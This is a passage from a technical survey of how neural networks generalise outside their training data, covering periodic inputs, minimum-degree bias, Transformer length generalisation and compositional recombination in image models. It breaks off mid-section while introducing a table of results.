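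Snake's parameter a sets the frequency that the network favours. Ziyin and colleagues recommend values up to about 0.56 for ordinary tasks and between 5 and 50 for periodic ones, so the predictions still depend partly on what the user assumes about the data. One small test used 25 body temperature readings taken over ten days, none of them between midnight and 8 a.m. The Snake network placed the daily minimum at about 4 a.m., which agrees with medical knowledge. ReLU and tanh networks predicted temperatures over 39 °C for twenty days later.

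A network biased towards cycles also predicts cycles where there may be none. One such network, trained on US share prices up to January 2020, predicted the next four months with the lowest error of the methods compared. It also forecast a recession from May 2020 until early 2022, but US share prices rose to record highs in that period.

### The same network with different inputs

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, put the periodicity into the inputs. They compare sin(x) with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial,

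x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880.

On the training window from −π to π, sin(x) and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial around 0 differ by at most 0.007. At x = 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

The networks had five hidden layers of tanh units and were trained on noise-free values of sin(x) in the training window, then tested from π to 3π. One version received x as input, and the other received sin(x) and cos(x). The test also included two pretrained models with their weights unchanged: TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data, and TimesFM, which forecasts time series. The reported error is the average absolute error divided by the average absolute value of the true outputs, so a model that always predicted zero would score 100%.

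| Model | Error beyond the window, raw input | Error beyond the window, sine and cosine inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh network | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |

Inside the window, the tanh network's error was 0.3% with either kind of input, so the fit there didn't reveal the difference outside it. The new inputs work because they wrap the number line around a circle. The input x = 7 lands on the same point as x = 7 − 2π ≈ 0.72, which is inside the window, so extrapolation becomes interpolation. One of the new inputs is also the target itself, so a low error is unsurprising. The raw-input results are more informative because they show how little the data affected those models' predictions outside the window. When the training values came from the polynomial instead, the tanh network's error there was still 154.3% against the sine and 100.5% against the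 polynomial. It had learned nearly the same curve as before, which levels off like a tanh unit. TimesFM continued both datasets as a wave, presumably because of its pretraining.

A network given waves of the wrong frequency can still do well on familiar inputs. In a related test with several periodic inputs, waves with a frequency 10% too low gave an error of 0.004 on familiar inputs, compared with 0.008 for the exact frequency. On new inputs, the error was 0.258 for the wrong frequency, 0.008 for the exact one and 0.554 for raw inputs. Even the exact frequency worked only with enough examples, and the number needed grew roughly as 4^d, where d is the number of periodic inputs. For eight inputs, that is about 65,000 examples.

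### Can the sample tell two candidates apart?

Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on what data from the window can settle. Suppose one of two known functions, P₁ or P₂, produced the data, and every output has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the functions on the window. The proposition covers every procedure that uses n such examples to name the true function, including a comparison of training losses and cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the sample for testing. For at least one of the two functions, the procedure is right with a probability of at most

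Φ(√n·ε/(2σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z.

The proof treats the n outputs as one point in n-dimensional space. Each of the two functions gives a centre for this point, and the noise spreads the point equally in all directions around the true centre. The best procedure picks the nearer centre, and it is right with probability Φ(S/(2σ)), where S is the distance between the centres. On average, S² is at most n·ε². Because the probability rises ever more slowly as S² increases, the average probability of being right is at most Φ(ε√n/(2σ)).

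For the sine and its polynomial, ε is 0.0016. If we add noise with σ = 0.1, the limits are:

| Examples | Highest guaranteed chance of naming the right function |
|---|---|
| 100 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 79% |
| 100,000 | 99.4% |

With 100 examples, no procedure can distinguish the sine from this polynomial much better than a coin toss. As the number of examples n grows, the limit on accuracy rises towards 100% and no longer restricts what a procedure can achieve. The change comes when n is around σ²/ε², which is about 3,900 here. Infinite data would therefore distinguish the two, as we should expect of two analytic functions.

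In two cases, no amount of data settles which function is correct. First, if the functions agree exactly on the window, as the two fillings of the V did, ε is zero and the limit stays at 50% for every n. Second, by Trefethen's theorem, if the set of candidates is broad enough, then for any finite n it contains another function that the sample cannot rule out.

Aguilar and colleagues conclude that data from a single window cannot identify the right continuation. Their proposition supports this only when noise dominates, and they acknowledge that it does not apply to their own sine experiment, which had no noise. The data in that experiment were enough to rule out the polynomial. The raw-input network failed because its inductive bias favoured a curve that was neither the sine nor the polynomial.

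### Tests in the natural sciences

Four more experiments compare standard inputs with inputs based on scientific knowledge. The last two rows of the table give the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task | Test data | Standard inputs | Informed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated reaction rates | Concentrations outside the training range | 24.4% error | 0.0% error |
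| Orbital periods of exoplanets | Planets more than half the Earth–Sun distance from their star | 79.0% error | 3.8% error |
| Recognising protein-coding DNA | Tuberculosis bacterium, after training on yeast | 0.459 | 0.750 |
| Recognising tumours in tissue images | A hospital not in the training data | 0.754 | 0.984 |

In the first two rows, the informed inputs went to a linear model instead of a network. The inputs were products of concentrations in one case and logarithms in the other. Taking logarithms turns Kepler's third law into a straight line. A network given the same inputs had errors of 16.9% and 60.9%, so most of the improvement came from combining the right inputs with a model that continues in straight lines.

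For DNA, the informed model could use the three-letter pattern of the genetic code, the positions of its stop signals and the amino acids the sequence would produce. It did better than the standard versions on all five new organisms, of which the tuberculosis bacterium was the hardest. For the tissue images, Aguilar and colleagues used a physical model of how dyes absorb light to match colours across hospitals. Simply standardising each image's colour channels did just as well, at 0.987, so the physics was not essential. Randomly recolouring the images lowered the score to 0.631.

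### Data just past the boundary

Cross-validation tests candidate models only within the range of the training data, where good candidates make similar predictions. Another method tests them on a thin strip just outside the data they were fitted to. In 300 trials, Aguilar and colleagues fitted sin(x) by linear regression with four sets of features: sine and cosine, powers of x up to the seventh, powers up to the ninth, and x alone. Cross-validation selected sine and cosine in 81.3% of the trials and one of the polynomials in the rest. The strip test selected sine and cosine every time, and still did when they varied the noise from 0.001 to 1.

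The strip can be narrow. If two candidates move apart at a rate of at least r beyond the edge, a strip of width √3·ε/r is enough to make their typical difference there as large as ε, their typical difference on the whole window. The sine and the polynomial separate at a rate of about 0.024 at x = π, so a strip about 0.12 wide is enough, compared with a window 6.28 wide. The strip must still contain enough examples to detect the difference despite the noise.

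These examples come from outside the window, so they are the new kind of data that a support gap requires. Someone with a fixed dataset can imitate this by training on the inner examples and testing on the outermost ones. This exposes candidates that go wrong just beyond the inner examples, but a candidate that stays close to the truth across the held-out strip and departs from it further out would still pass.

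## Which rule does a network apply to unseen combinations and longer sequences?

Many inputs are combinations of separate parts, such as votes, digits or words, rather than quantities on a number line. A gap is then a set of combinations that never occur in training, and there is no curve to continue across it. Networks still fill these gaps in a regular way, and for yes-or-no inputs we can sometimes predict the formula a network will learn.

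In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study an extreme case in which a network trains on every input in one part of the domain and on none in the rest, so sampling leaves no gaps in the part it trains on. They measure the network's average error on the unseen part.

### Polynomials in yes-or-no variables

Write +1 for yes and −1 for no. Every function of d such variables is a sum of monomials, which are products of distinct variables (the constant 1 also counts). Squares never appear, because x² is always 1. The coefficient of a monomial is the average, over all 2^d inputs, of the function times that monomial. The majority of three votes, for example, is

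(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

The degree of a monomial is the number of variables in it. A function's degree profile lists the sum of its squared coefficients at each degree, starting from the highest. For the majority function, the profile is (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0). The smaller of two profiles is the one with the smaller entry at the highest degree where they differ. The minimum-degree exact fit is the function with the smallest profile among those that fit the training data exactly. There is only one, because averaging two different exact fits with equal profiles would give a third with a smaller profile.

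### Three voters

Suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote no in the training data. At least one of x₁ and x₂ is then 1, so (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is zero on every example, and adding any multiple of it to the majority function leaves the fit unchanged. Adding ½x₃(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) cancels the degree-three term and gives the minimum-degree exact fit:

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2.

This function equals the majority on all six seen combinations but not on the other two:

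| Votes | Majority | Minimum-degree fit |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1, −1, −1 | −1 | −3 |

In the first row, voter 3 outvotes the other two. In the second row, the output is not a possible result of a vote. The function has a lower degree than the majority, but its profile is (0, 1/2, 3/2, 0), so its squared coefficients add up to 2, compared with 1 for the majority.

Abbe and colleagues tested this example with 37 irrelevant votes added to the input and about 33,000 training examples. A random features model, described below, learned the minimum-degree fit, and a Transformer came close. An ordinary fully connected network with four hidden layers kept noticeably more of the x₁x₂x₃ term, as did a mean-field network, which is very wide and scaled in a way that lets its features change during training. No network recovered the majority function, even though it treats the three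 voters alike and the minimum-degree fit does not.

### Why low degree wins

A random features model is a network with one hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights:

f(x) = (1/√N) · Σᵢ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

The weights wᵢ and bᵢ keep their random initial values, and σ is the activation function. If the aᵢ start at zero, gradient descent finds the exact fit with the smallest Σaᵢ², as in the linear models discussed earlier.

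With d inputs and the usual scaling, the average squared coefficient of a degree-k monomial in one random unit is of order 1/d^k, so building a high-degree monomial takes large output weights. Ignoring constants, a simplified penalty for a function is the sum of its squared coefficients, each multiplied by d^k. With 40 inputs, the penalty is about 16,000 for the majority function and 860 for the minimum-degree fit. The fit with the smallest penalty still contains a little of x₁x₂x₃, with a coefficient of −1/(d + 1), which is about −0.06 for 15 inputs and −0.02 for 40.

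Abbe and colleagues prove that the model converges to the minimum-degree exact fit as the number of units and then the number of inputs go to infinity. The result requires a sparse target, one that depends on a fixed number of the inputs, and an activation function that meets a condition ReLU fails. ReLU units contain unusually little of the odd degrees above one, so nothing in a ReLU model favors degree three over degree four. In one test, x₃x₄x₅ could replace x₀x₃x₄x₅ without changing the fit to the training data. A model with the activation (1 + z)⁶ used x₃x₄x₅ instead, while the ReLU model gave both terms equal coefficients.

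They also prove a result for networks of linear units, where the only possible saving is to replace a variable that is always 1 in training with a constant. A single linear layer that starts at zero splits the constant equally between its bias term and the weight on that variable, because both receive the same gradient. With two fully connected layers and small initial weights, the final bias term learns almost all of the constant, because its gradient starts at an ordinary size while the gradients for all other parameters start as small as the initial weights. The theorem requires the output weights to start larger than those of the first layer. A similar theorem covers diagonal linear networks, which keep each input separate, with two or more layers. For deeper fully connected networks, the claim is a conjecture supported by an experiment with four layers.

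### Transformers, and where the bias weakens

There is no such proof for Transformers. Abbe and colleagues trained one on three target functions with 15 input bits, and each time it learned a function close to the minimum-degree fit. For the product x₀x₁, with the combination (−1, −1) missing, it learned roughly x₀ + x₁ − 1. Another target was a sum of fifteen three-bit products arranged in a ring, so rotating the bits doesn't change its value. The Transformer again learned something close to the lower-degree function, which lacks this symmetry. Penalising outputs that changed when the bits were reordered cut its generalisation error from 8.14 to 0.95, apparently averaged over both seen and unseen inputs. The penalty used random inputs from the whole domain, so training did include inputs from the gap, though not their correct outputs.

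The bias can be partial. If the target is xᵢxⱼ and xᵢ is always 1 in training, every exact fit that uses only these two bits has the form

(1 − α)xⱼ + αxᵢxⱼ,

where α is called the leakage. When xᵢ changes to −1, the output is (1 − 2α)xⱼ. The correct answer, −xⱼ, needs α = 1, whereas the minimum-degree fit has α = 0. In the fully connected network, leakage rose with the learning rate, although it stayed below 0.5 in that test.

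Leakage also rises when there are few irrelevant inputs. When a Transformer's entire input was four bits, with one frozen, it almost recovered the product of all four. With a few irrelevant bits added, it learned the minimum-degree fit instead.

In these Transformers, every position can use information from every other. Most language models use causal attention, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. With causal attention and no information about position, the bias depended on where the relevant bits were. Leakage was 0.55 when the relevant bits were the first two of 16 and the first was frozen, and 0.47 when they were the last two and the last was frozen. In six other placements it was at most 0.15. Adding position information reduced the largest value to 0.17. The minimum-degree rule is therefore a less reliable guide to language models than the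 main experiments suggest.

### Inputs with more than two values

Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, tried a Transformer on inputs that could be −1, 0 or 1. The target was x₁x₂, and at least one of the two variables was 1 in every training example. The lowest-degree exact fit is again x₁ + x₂ − 1. With 13 irrelevant inputs and a moderate learning rate, the Transformer instead came very close to a polynomial of degree four:

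½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²).

This equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂ on all nine combinations. If one variable is 1, their product and minimum both equal the other variable, so taking the minimum is a sensible rule for the training data.

| Unseen input | Product | Lowest-degree fit | Function learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0, −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

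A high-degree function can therefore have a very short description. At one-tenth the learning rate, the Transformer had not settled after six million steps, but the x₁x₂ term already seemed likely to dominate.

Random features models also lose the bias in some cases. Suppose the target is the constant 1, x₁ is always 1 in the training data, and the other inputs take at least three values. A model with activation (1 + z)² then converges to 0.4x₁ + 0.6, which keeps the unused variable even as the number of inputs goes to infinity. Pushkin and colleagues prove that the model favours the lowest degree again if the random weights shrink towards zero, for polynomial activations with no missing powers. It also does so if the data are encoded as roots of unity, points spaced evenly around a circle in the complex plane. The values +1 and −1 are the two-point case, so the low-degree result for yes-or-no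 inputs depends partly on how they are encoded.

### Longer sequences are a support gap

A source that produces sequences only up to some length leaves a support gap at every greater length. Abbe and colleagues apply the minimum-degree rule to this gap using the parity function x₁x₂…x_d, which is −1 when an odd number of bits are −1. A bit equal to +1 doesn't change the product, so they treat the number of −1s as the length. They train on all inputs in which at most r bits are −1.

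With three bits and r = 1, the minimum-degree exact fit is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2. It returns −3 when two bits are −1, where the parity is 1, and −5 when all three are, where the parity is −1. In general there is exactly one function of degree at most r that fits the data, and for the parity of k bits its mean squared error over all inputs exceeds

C(k − 1, r)²,

where C(k − 1, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from k − 1. For 15 bits and r = 10, the training data include 94% of all possible inputs, yet the bound is above a million. This number applies to the exact minimum-degree fit, not to a trained network, whose bias can be leaky. When Abbe and colleagues trained a fully connected network on this task, lowering r moved its coefficients from the full product to low-degree terms, as the theory predicts.

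The same bias can help when long inputs are available. The network learned the parity of 30 bits when it was trained first on inputs with at most one −1, then at most two, and so on. It failed when it was trained on examples in mixed order, even with 100,000 of them.

*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats the size of a problem as a number of dimensions. Adding two four-digit numbers involves four pairs of digits, and five-digit addition has a fifth pair that never varies in four-digit training data. Chen and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem for this case. When performance is averaged over all functions that fit the smaller problems, every way of using the extra dimensions does equally well.

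An architecture can lead a network to the right rule when the training data don't determine it. Suppose the target is 4x₁ + 3x₂ and x₂ is always 1 in training. The minimum-degree fit is 4x₁ + 3, which ignores x₂. If the model receives only the combination 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, it has to multiply that input by 5 to fit the data, which gives the correct function everywhere. The paper's example also gives the model a second combination, 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂, which undoes the benefit. The squared first-degree coefficients then sum to 16 for 4x₁ + 3 and 25 for the true function, so the wrong function again has the smaller degree profile.

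### Position encodings

Attention compares the contents of positions, so a Transformer usually receives separate information about their order. An absolute encoding gives each position its own vector or weights. A relative encoding depends only on the distance between two positions.

Chen and colleagues analyse a simplified attention layer whose weights depend only on position. With absolute encoding and very small initial weights, the weights for positions beyond the training length end at zero, so the model ignores those positions. With relative encoding, all pairs of positions the same distance apart share one weight. The layer then generalises to longer sequences exactly when every distance the target rule uses also occurs in training. For example, a layer trained on sequences of up to five symbols would generalise a rule that compares neighbours, but not one that depends on the symbol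 seven places back.

Relative distance doesn't help if the format hides the structure of the problem. The string "1+1234=" is shorter than "123+123=" but contains a longer number. Whether two digits belong together depends on how far each is from the start of its own number, not on how far apart they are in the string. Chen and colleagues therefore designed RPE-Square, an encoding that compares distances measured from special symbols such as the plus sign. After training on strings of one to five symbols, a Transformer with this encoding could copy strings of six to ten. It also generalized from four-digit to five-digit addition. A standard relative encoding failed both tests. These are short extensions on simple tasks, and the designers already knew what kind of misalignment they had to correct.

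Adding a few long sequences to the training set can also make a large difference. Chen and colleagues point out that this does not contradict their theorem, because even a few such examples rule out functions that ignore the later positions.

### Memory and short programs

Memory is another part of the architecture that affects length generalisation. Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 models on 15 sequence tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts formal languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them. Regular languages, the simplest class, need only a fixed amount of memory. Context-free languages need a stack, which returns the most recently stored item first, and context-sensitive languages need a tape that the machine can read and write in any order.

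On tasks higher in the hierarchy, training on more short sequences did not help some architectures generalise, even though they had enough capacity to fit the training data perfectly. Adding a stack or tape to recurrent networks let them solve some of these tasks.

The hierarchy is a poor guide to which tasks are hard for Transformers, however. Parity is regular and needs only one bit of memory, yet Transformers generalise poorly to longer inputs on it. Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, propose a different measure of difficulty. They define RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, which is a programming language whose operations correspond to what a Transformer's layers can compute. They conjecture that a Transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length.

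| Extends to longer inputs | Usually fails to extend |
|---|---|
| Counting | Parity |
| Finding the most frequent item | Addition |
| Sorting | |
| Copying a string without repeated symbols | Copying a string with repeated symbols |

The two copying tasks show why program length matters. If no symbol repeats, a program can find the last symbol it wrote in the original and copy the one after it, which works at any length. If symbols repeat, several places match, so the program has to keep track of its position. Zhou and colleagues also used their conjecture to improve training on parity and addition, and they report the first strong length generalisation on these tasks by Transformers trained from scratch.

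*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) changes the network instead. Some tasks with no known RASP-L program become simple if the program can repeat a step. The researchers therefore run the same layers repeatedly, more times for harder problems, and report better length generalisation than the baseline methods.

### Low degree or short program?

The minimum-degree rule and the program rule sometimes make different predictions. Zhou and colleagues describe one such case for Transformers, where the target is a Boolean AND that depends on every input and only the program rule predicts correctly. Abbe and colleagues reply that these are boundary cases, and that the minimum-degree bias returns once there are enough irrelevant inputs.

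That reply fits their experiments with bits, but it does not cover Pushkin and colleagues' Transformer, which learned to take the smaller of two numbers despite having 13 irrelevant inputs. Taking the minimum is a short procedure even though its polynomial has degree four, so the result fits better with a preference for short programs. Nobody seems to have tested that explanation on this example. For sparse functions of bits, the minimum-degree rule has the advantage of giving exact coefficients that experiments can check.

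The program account also has a weakness, since training may not find a short program even when one exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a task solved by a short RASP program may still be hard to learn, because a large Transformer with random initial weights mixes many computations together.

### What theory can guarantee about length

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. They use C-RASP, a version of the language built around counting, and the limit Transformer, a mathematical object that describes a single algorithm for inputs of every length. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), the guarantee applies to a series of Transformers trained on increasingly long sequences. If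 C-RASP can express the task, these Transformers eventually settle on the same algorithm, which generalises to greater lengths. The basic version of C-RASP covers Transformers without position encodings, and a version with operations on positions covers absolute encodings.

A guarantee that a Transformer will eventually generalise doesn't tell an engineer whether training on 100 tokens is enough. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account its authors know, but reviews results showing that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length for C-RASP in general. A bound does exist for a version with limited numerical precision, but it is exponential. Real Transformers often generalise after training on much shorter sequences, so this worst-case bound is a poor guide to the training length an ordinary task needs.

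More short examples would not fill the gap. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes growing evidence that model size and the number of examples often do not decide whether a Transformer generalises to longer inputs. According to *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), the number of examples determines how reliably the data identify the target function, while their length determines how far beyond them the model can extrapolate. A few long examples can therefore be more useful than many short ones.

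### Architectures and broken rules

Sequences can also fall outside the training distribution without being longer, as in the earlier tests of rule extrapolation on aⁿbⁿ. Mészáros and colleagues ran such tests on six languages, each defined by two rules. The table shows how often each architecture satisfied one rule after the prompt broke the other. The xLSTM is a recent extension of the LSTM, and "chance" means choosing every token at random.

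| Language | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b, even number of a's | 50% | 86% | 68% | 59% | 45% |
| b's, then an even number of a's | 50% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 7% |
| aⁿbⁿ | 15% | 38% | 44% | 30% | 66% |
| Nested brackets of two kinds | 13% | 54% | 69% | 64% | 98% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.3% | 7% | 12% | 10% | 19% |
| Paired brackets, nesting optional | 13% | 100% | 77% | 68% | 98% |

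The first two languages are regular, the next two context-free and the last two context-sensitive. The Transformer did worst on the regular ones, both of which again require it to track parity, in this case whether the number of a's is even. But it also scored below chance on ordinary prompts in these languages, with 39% and 16% for the same rule, so its low scores are not due to the broken rule alone. Its test loss was nearly the same as the LSTM's. The results for the first language had a standard deviation of 46 percentage points between runs.

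The Transformer came first or close to it on the other four languages. As in the earlier results, the scores are the best values reached during training, so they show an architecture's peak performance rather than what an engineer would get by stopping at the lowest loss.

Mészáros and colleagues also tracked the probabilities a Transformer gave to every eight-letter string of a's and b's while it learned aⁿbⁿ. The probabilities were roughly even at first. Training first moved probability towards strings with all the a's before the b's, and only later narrowed this set to strings with equal numbers of each. The researchers attribute this to simplicity bias, because a program that only puts the a's before the b's is shorter than one that also makes their numbers equal.

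## How do image models fill in what their training images left out?

The gaps in an image model's training data are often missing combinations. Suppose the training images include red squares, red circles and blue squares, but no blue circles. A recognition network trained on them may later have to label a blue circle, and a generator trained on them may produce one, or something even less like the training images.

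### Three known cells and one missing one

Give each combination a number for the network to predict:

| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 3 |
| Blue | 4 | ? |

If the effects of colour and shape add, changing red to blue adds 3, so the blue circle gets 6. If they multiply, changing red to blue multiplies the number by 4, so the blue circle gets 12. A learner that copies a neighbouring cell answers 3 or 4. All of these rules fit the three known cells exactly, so more images from those cells would not help choose between them. The minimum-degree bias would give 6, because any other answer needs a term that multiplies the two features.

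A kernel model, which predicts from the similarity between inputs, can give other answers. If similarity is the number of features two cells share, it is 2 for a cell and itself, 1 for cells in the same row or column, and 0 for opposite corners. The exact fit with the smallest norm then predicts 3 + 4 − 1 = 6. If each cell also has a feature of its own, its similarity to itself rises to 3 and the prediction drops to about 2.7, because training assigns part of each known value to these extra features, and the blue circle's extra feature gets no training.

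In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) show that any kernel model of this kind can only add up values that it has assigned to the parts, and combinations of parts, in its training data. To follow a rule that multiplies values, a model needs something more, such as features that change during training or outputs on a logarithmic scale.

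### Rules and resemblance

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) uses a design from psychology to test how a learner handles a combination of features missing from its training data. A rule-based learner uses as few features as it can. An exemplar-based learner compares a new case with past examples on every feature. In the paper's example, "dax" means a green object and "fep" a purple one, whatever the shape, and the test object is a green circle.

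| Condition | Training objects | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamonds, purple circles | Whether colour or shape is easier to learn |
| Zero shot | Green diamonds, purple diamonds | Whether the learner can apply colour to a new shape |
| Partial exposure | Green diamonds, purple diamonds, purple circles | Whether the learner relies on a rule or on resemblance |

For a rule-based learner, the purple circles are further evidence that shape doesn't matter. An exemplar-based learner has no clear answer, because the green circle shares its colour with the daxes and its shape with some of the feps. The measure of exemplar bias is therefore the drop in accuracy from the zero-shot condition to partial exposure.

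In a test on points in a plane, Dasgupta and colleagues found no drop for a linear classifier, a large drop for a similarity-based model, and something in between for small ReLU networks. The drop grew when they widened the hidden layer from 2 units to 16. It was about the same in a deeper network with 16 units in total.

The effect was much larger in text. An LSTM had to judge whether film reviews were positive, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. Its accuracy on the missing combination was 84% when no training review contained the word, but fell to 30.1% when the training set also included reviews with the word from the opposite class only.

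Face photographs gave a similar result. The researchers trained ten-layer image classifiers on data without blond men, and then tested them on blond men:

| Question | Neighbouring group | Accuracy without that group | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a man? | Blond women | 75.1% | 60.2% |
| Is this person blond? | Men who are not blond | 68.2% | 49.8% |

The classifiers did better on a combination of facial features they had never seen when a whole group of real photographs was left out of their training. Across six pairs of features, training with that group (partial exposure) never gave significantly better results than training without it (zero shot), regardless of the network's width or depth.

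Partial exposure also creates a correlation of 0.58 between the irrelevant feature and the label, which could be the whole explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that it is not, because another training mix with the same correlation gave accuracy close to the zero-shot level. But when the two classes are equally large, every other mix with that correlation must include examples of the test combination. In their control experiment on faces, these examples made up a quarter of one class, so the comparison doesn't rule out the correlation as the whole explanation.

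### Missing values and missing ranges

Real photographs differ in many ways at once, so several groups have used image collections in which they control every factor. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained more than 2,000 models to infer factors such as size, colour and position from an image. They used 17 approaches, including ordinary supervised learning, pretraining on ImageNet, and methods that aim for a disentangled representation, in which each internal number represents one factor.

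About 30% of the images went into training. The rest contained either new combinations of familiar values, values between the familiar ones, or values beyond them. The models' performance dropped sharply in all three cases on photographs of real objects attached to a robotic finger. On simple computer-drawn rooms, the models handled many new combinations and in-between values but still failed on values beyond the training range. Schott and colleagues suspect the rooms were easier because the floor, wall and object always occupy roughly the same parts of the picture.

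Across the datasets, when a factor such as size fell outside the range seen in training, the models' estimates of it moved towards its training average. Different architectures made similar mistakes. For example, a model trained on small and medium hearts tends to give a large heart a size within the training range, but still estimates its position accurately. This resembles the drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues later measured, but here it affected mainly the output for the unfamiliar factor.

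In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) trained variational autoencoders to compress and reconstruct images of simple shapes that varied in five factors. Splitting each factor into three ranges gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and the models could reconstruct images from a single combination missing from training. But they failed to reconstruct squares on the right-hand side when training left out all of them, even though it included squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

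In a harder task, a model had to change one feature of an image to match a second image. Lower losses are better:

| Left out of training | Loss on training cases | Loss on left-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| One combination of all five factors | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| A range of combinations | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| A range of values of one factor | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

Disentanglement had little effect on whether the models succeeded, but it did affect the kind of errors they made. Given a square on the right, models with entangled representations tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there, as in the "copy a neighbour" answer for the grid. A decoder given the true factors also failed. Montero and colleagues conclude that the models generalise by overall similarity, so they can fill a small gap surrounded by near-identical examples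 but not a large one.

Schott and colleagues ran a related test on models that work in the opposite direction, from images to factors. When they gave the final stage of their system a perfectly disentangled representation, it recovered the factors almost perfectly on new images. Recognition models therefore fail at extracting the factors from pixels, whereas Montero's decoders fail at turning correct factors back into pixels.

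Representing the objects in a scene separately may help a model fill these gaps. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) tests Slot Attention, a model that represents each object with its own set of numbers, on images left out of training, such as a heart at half of its rotations. After training on a specially designed dataset, the model could even reconstruct novel shapes.

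*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the link between disentanglement and recombination as unclear, and treats interacting factors as the hard case. Factors interact when the effect of one depends on another. For example, a 90-degree rotation changes how a heart looks but not a square, so a model can't simply take the change it learned from squares and add it to a heart.

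### More images or more combinations?

Collecting more images does not necessarily add the missing combinations. LAION-400M, a huge public collection of captioned images, has few or no examples of many plausible pairings, such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*).

The experiments used images with two labelled features, such as digit and colour. Each feature had n possible values, and each value appeared in training with only k values of the other feature. The researchers chose the best version of each network by its score on the test images, which tends to inflate the networks' scores. With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks recognised familiar combinations almost perfectly, but their accuracy at naming digits fell by about 78% on new combinations.

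The drops were still 60–80% with four times as many training images. But k was 1 in that test, so every 3 might be red and every red digit a 3. Nothing in the images then shows which label refers to colour and which to shape. Even unlimited images of this kind could not have closed the gap, so the result is weak evidence about collections in which features overlap more.

Adding combinations helped much more. The networks' performance changed roughly as follows:

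| Share of combinations in training | Internal representation | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Features hard to read out | About chance |
| 25–75% | Features easy to read out | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | Features combine by addition | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the last row, the network's internal vector for a blue circle is close to the sum of a vector for blue and a vector for circle. The arithmetic that gave 6 in the grid then works on whole vectors: the blue circle is the blue square plus the red circle minus the red square. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the sum is exact and the vectors are sufficiently independent, a linear classifier trained on two combinations per value can recognise all the others. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 combinations out of 100. Networks trained from scratch needed far more, because they developed the additive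 structure only after training on most of the combinations.

Large pretrained models already have some of this structure. Classifiers built on CLIP and DINOv2, two widely used image models, and trained on two combinations per feature value exceeded 90% accuracy on some features but did much worse on others. CLIP was better with colour and DINOv2 with shape. Neither recombined all features reliably, and both improved when the classifier was trained on more combinations.

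### When correct recombination is guaranteed

A proof that a model will fill in missing combinations correctly has to assume something about how the parts combine. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, describe an image with two parts as

f(z₁, z₂) = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂)),

where z₁ and z₂ list the properties of the parts, φ₁ and φ₂ draw each part separately, and C combines the drawings. In the grid, choosing addition or multiplication for C is what decides between 6 and 12. If the model uses the correct C, the guarantee needs these conditions, apart from some smoothness requirements:

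- Every value of each part appears somewhere in training.
- The training images reveal each part completely. If one shape can hide another, every pixel of the hidden shape has to be visible in at least one image.
- The model's separate drawings match the true ones at one starting point.

A model that then fits the training distribution exactly is also correct on every new combination. The reason is easiest to see when C is addition. If z₂ stays fixed, only φ₁ can change the image, so the training data show how φ₁ changes at every value of z₁. The starting point fixes the remaining constant.

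The researchers tested this on images of two simple shapes. In training, one shape kept its basic form while the other varied. Each score below is the share of variation explained, and a negative score means the model did worse than always predicting the average image.

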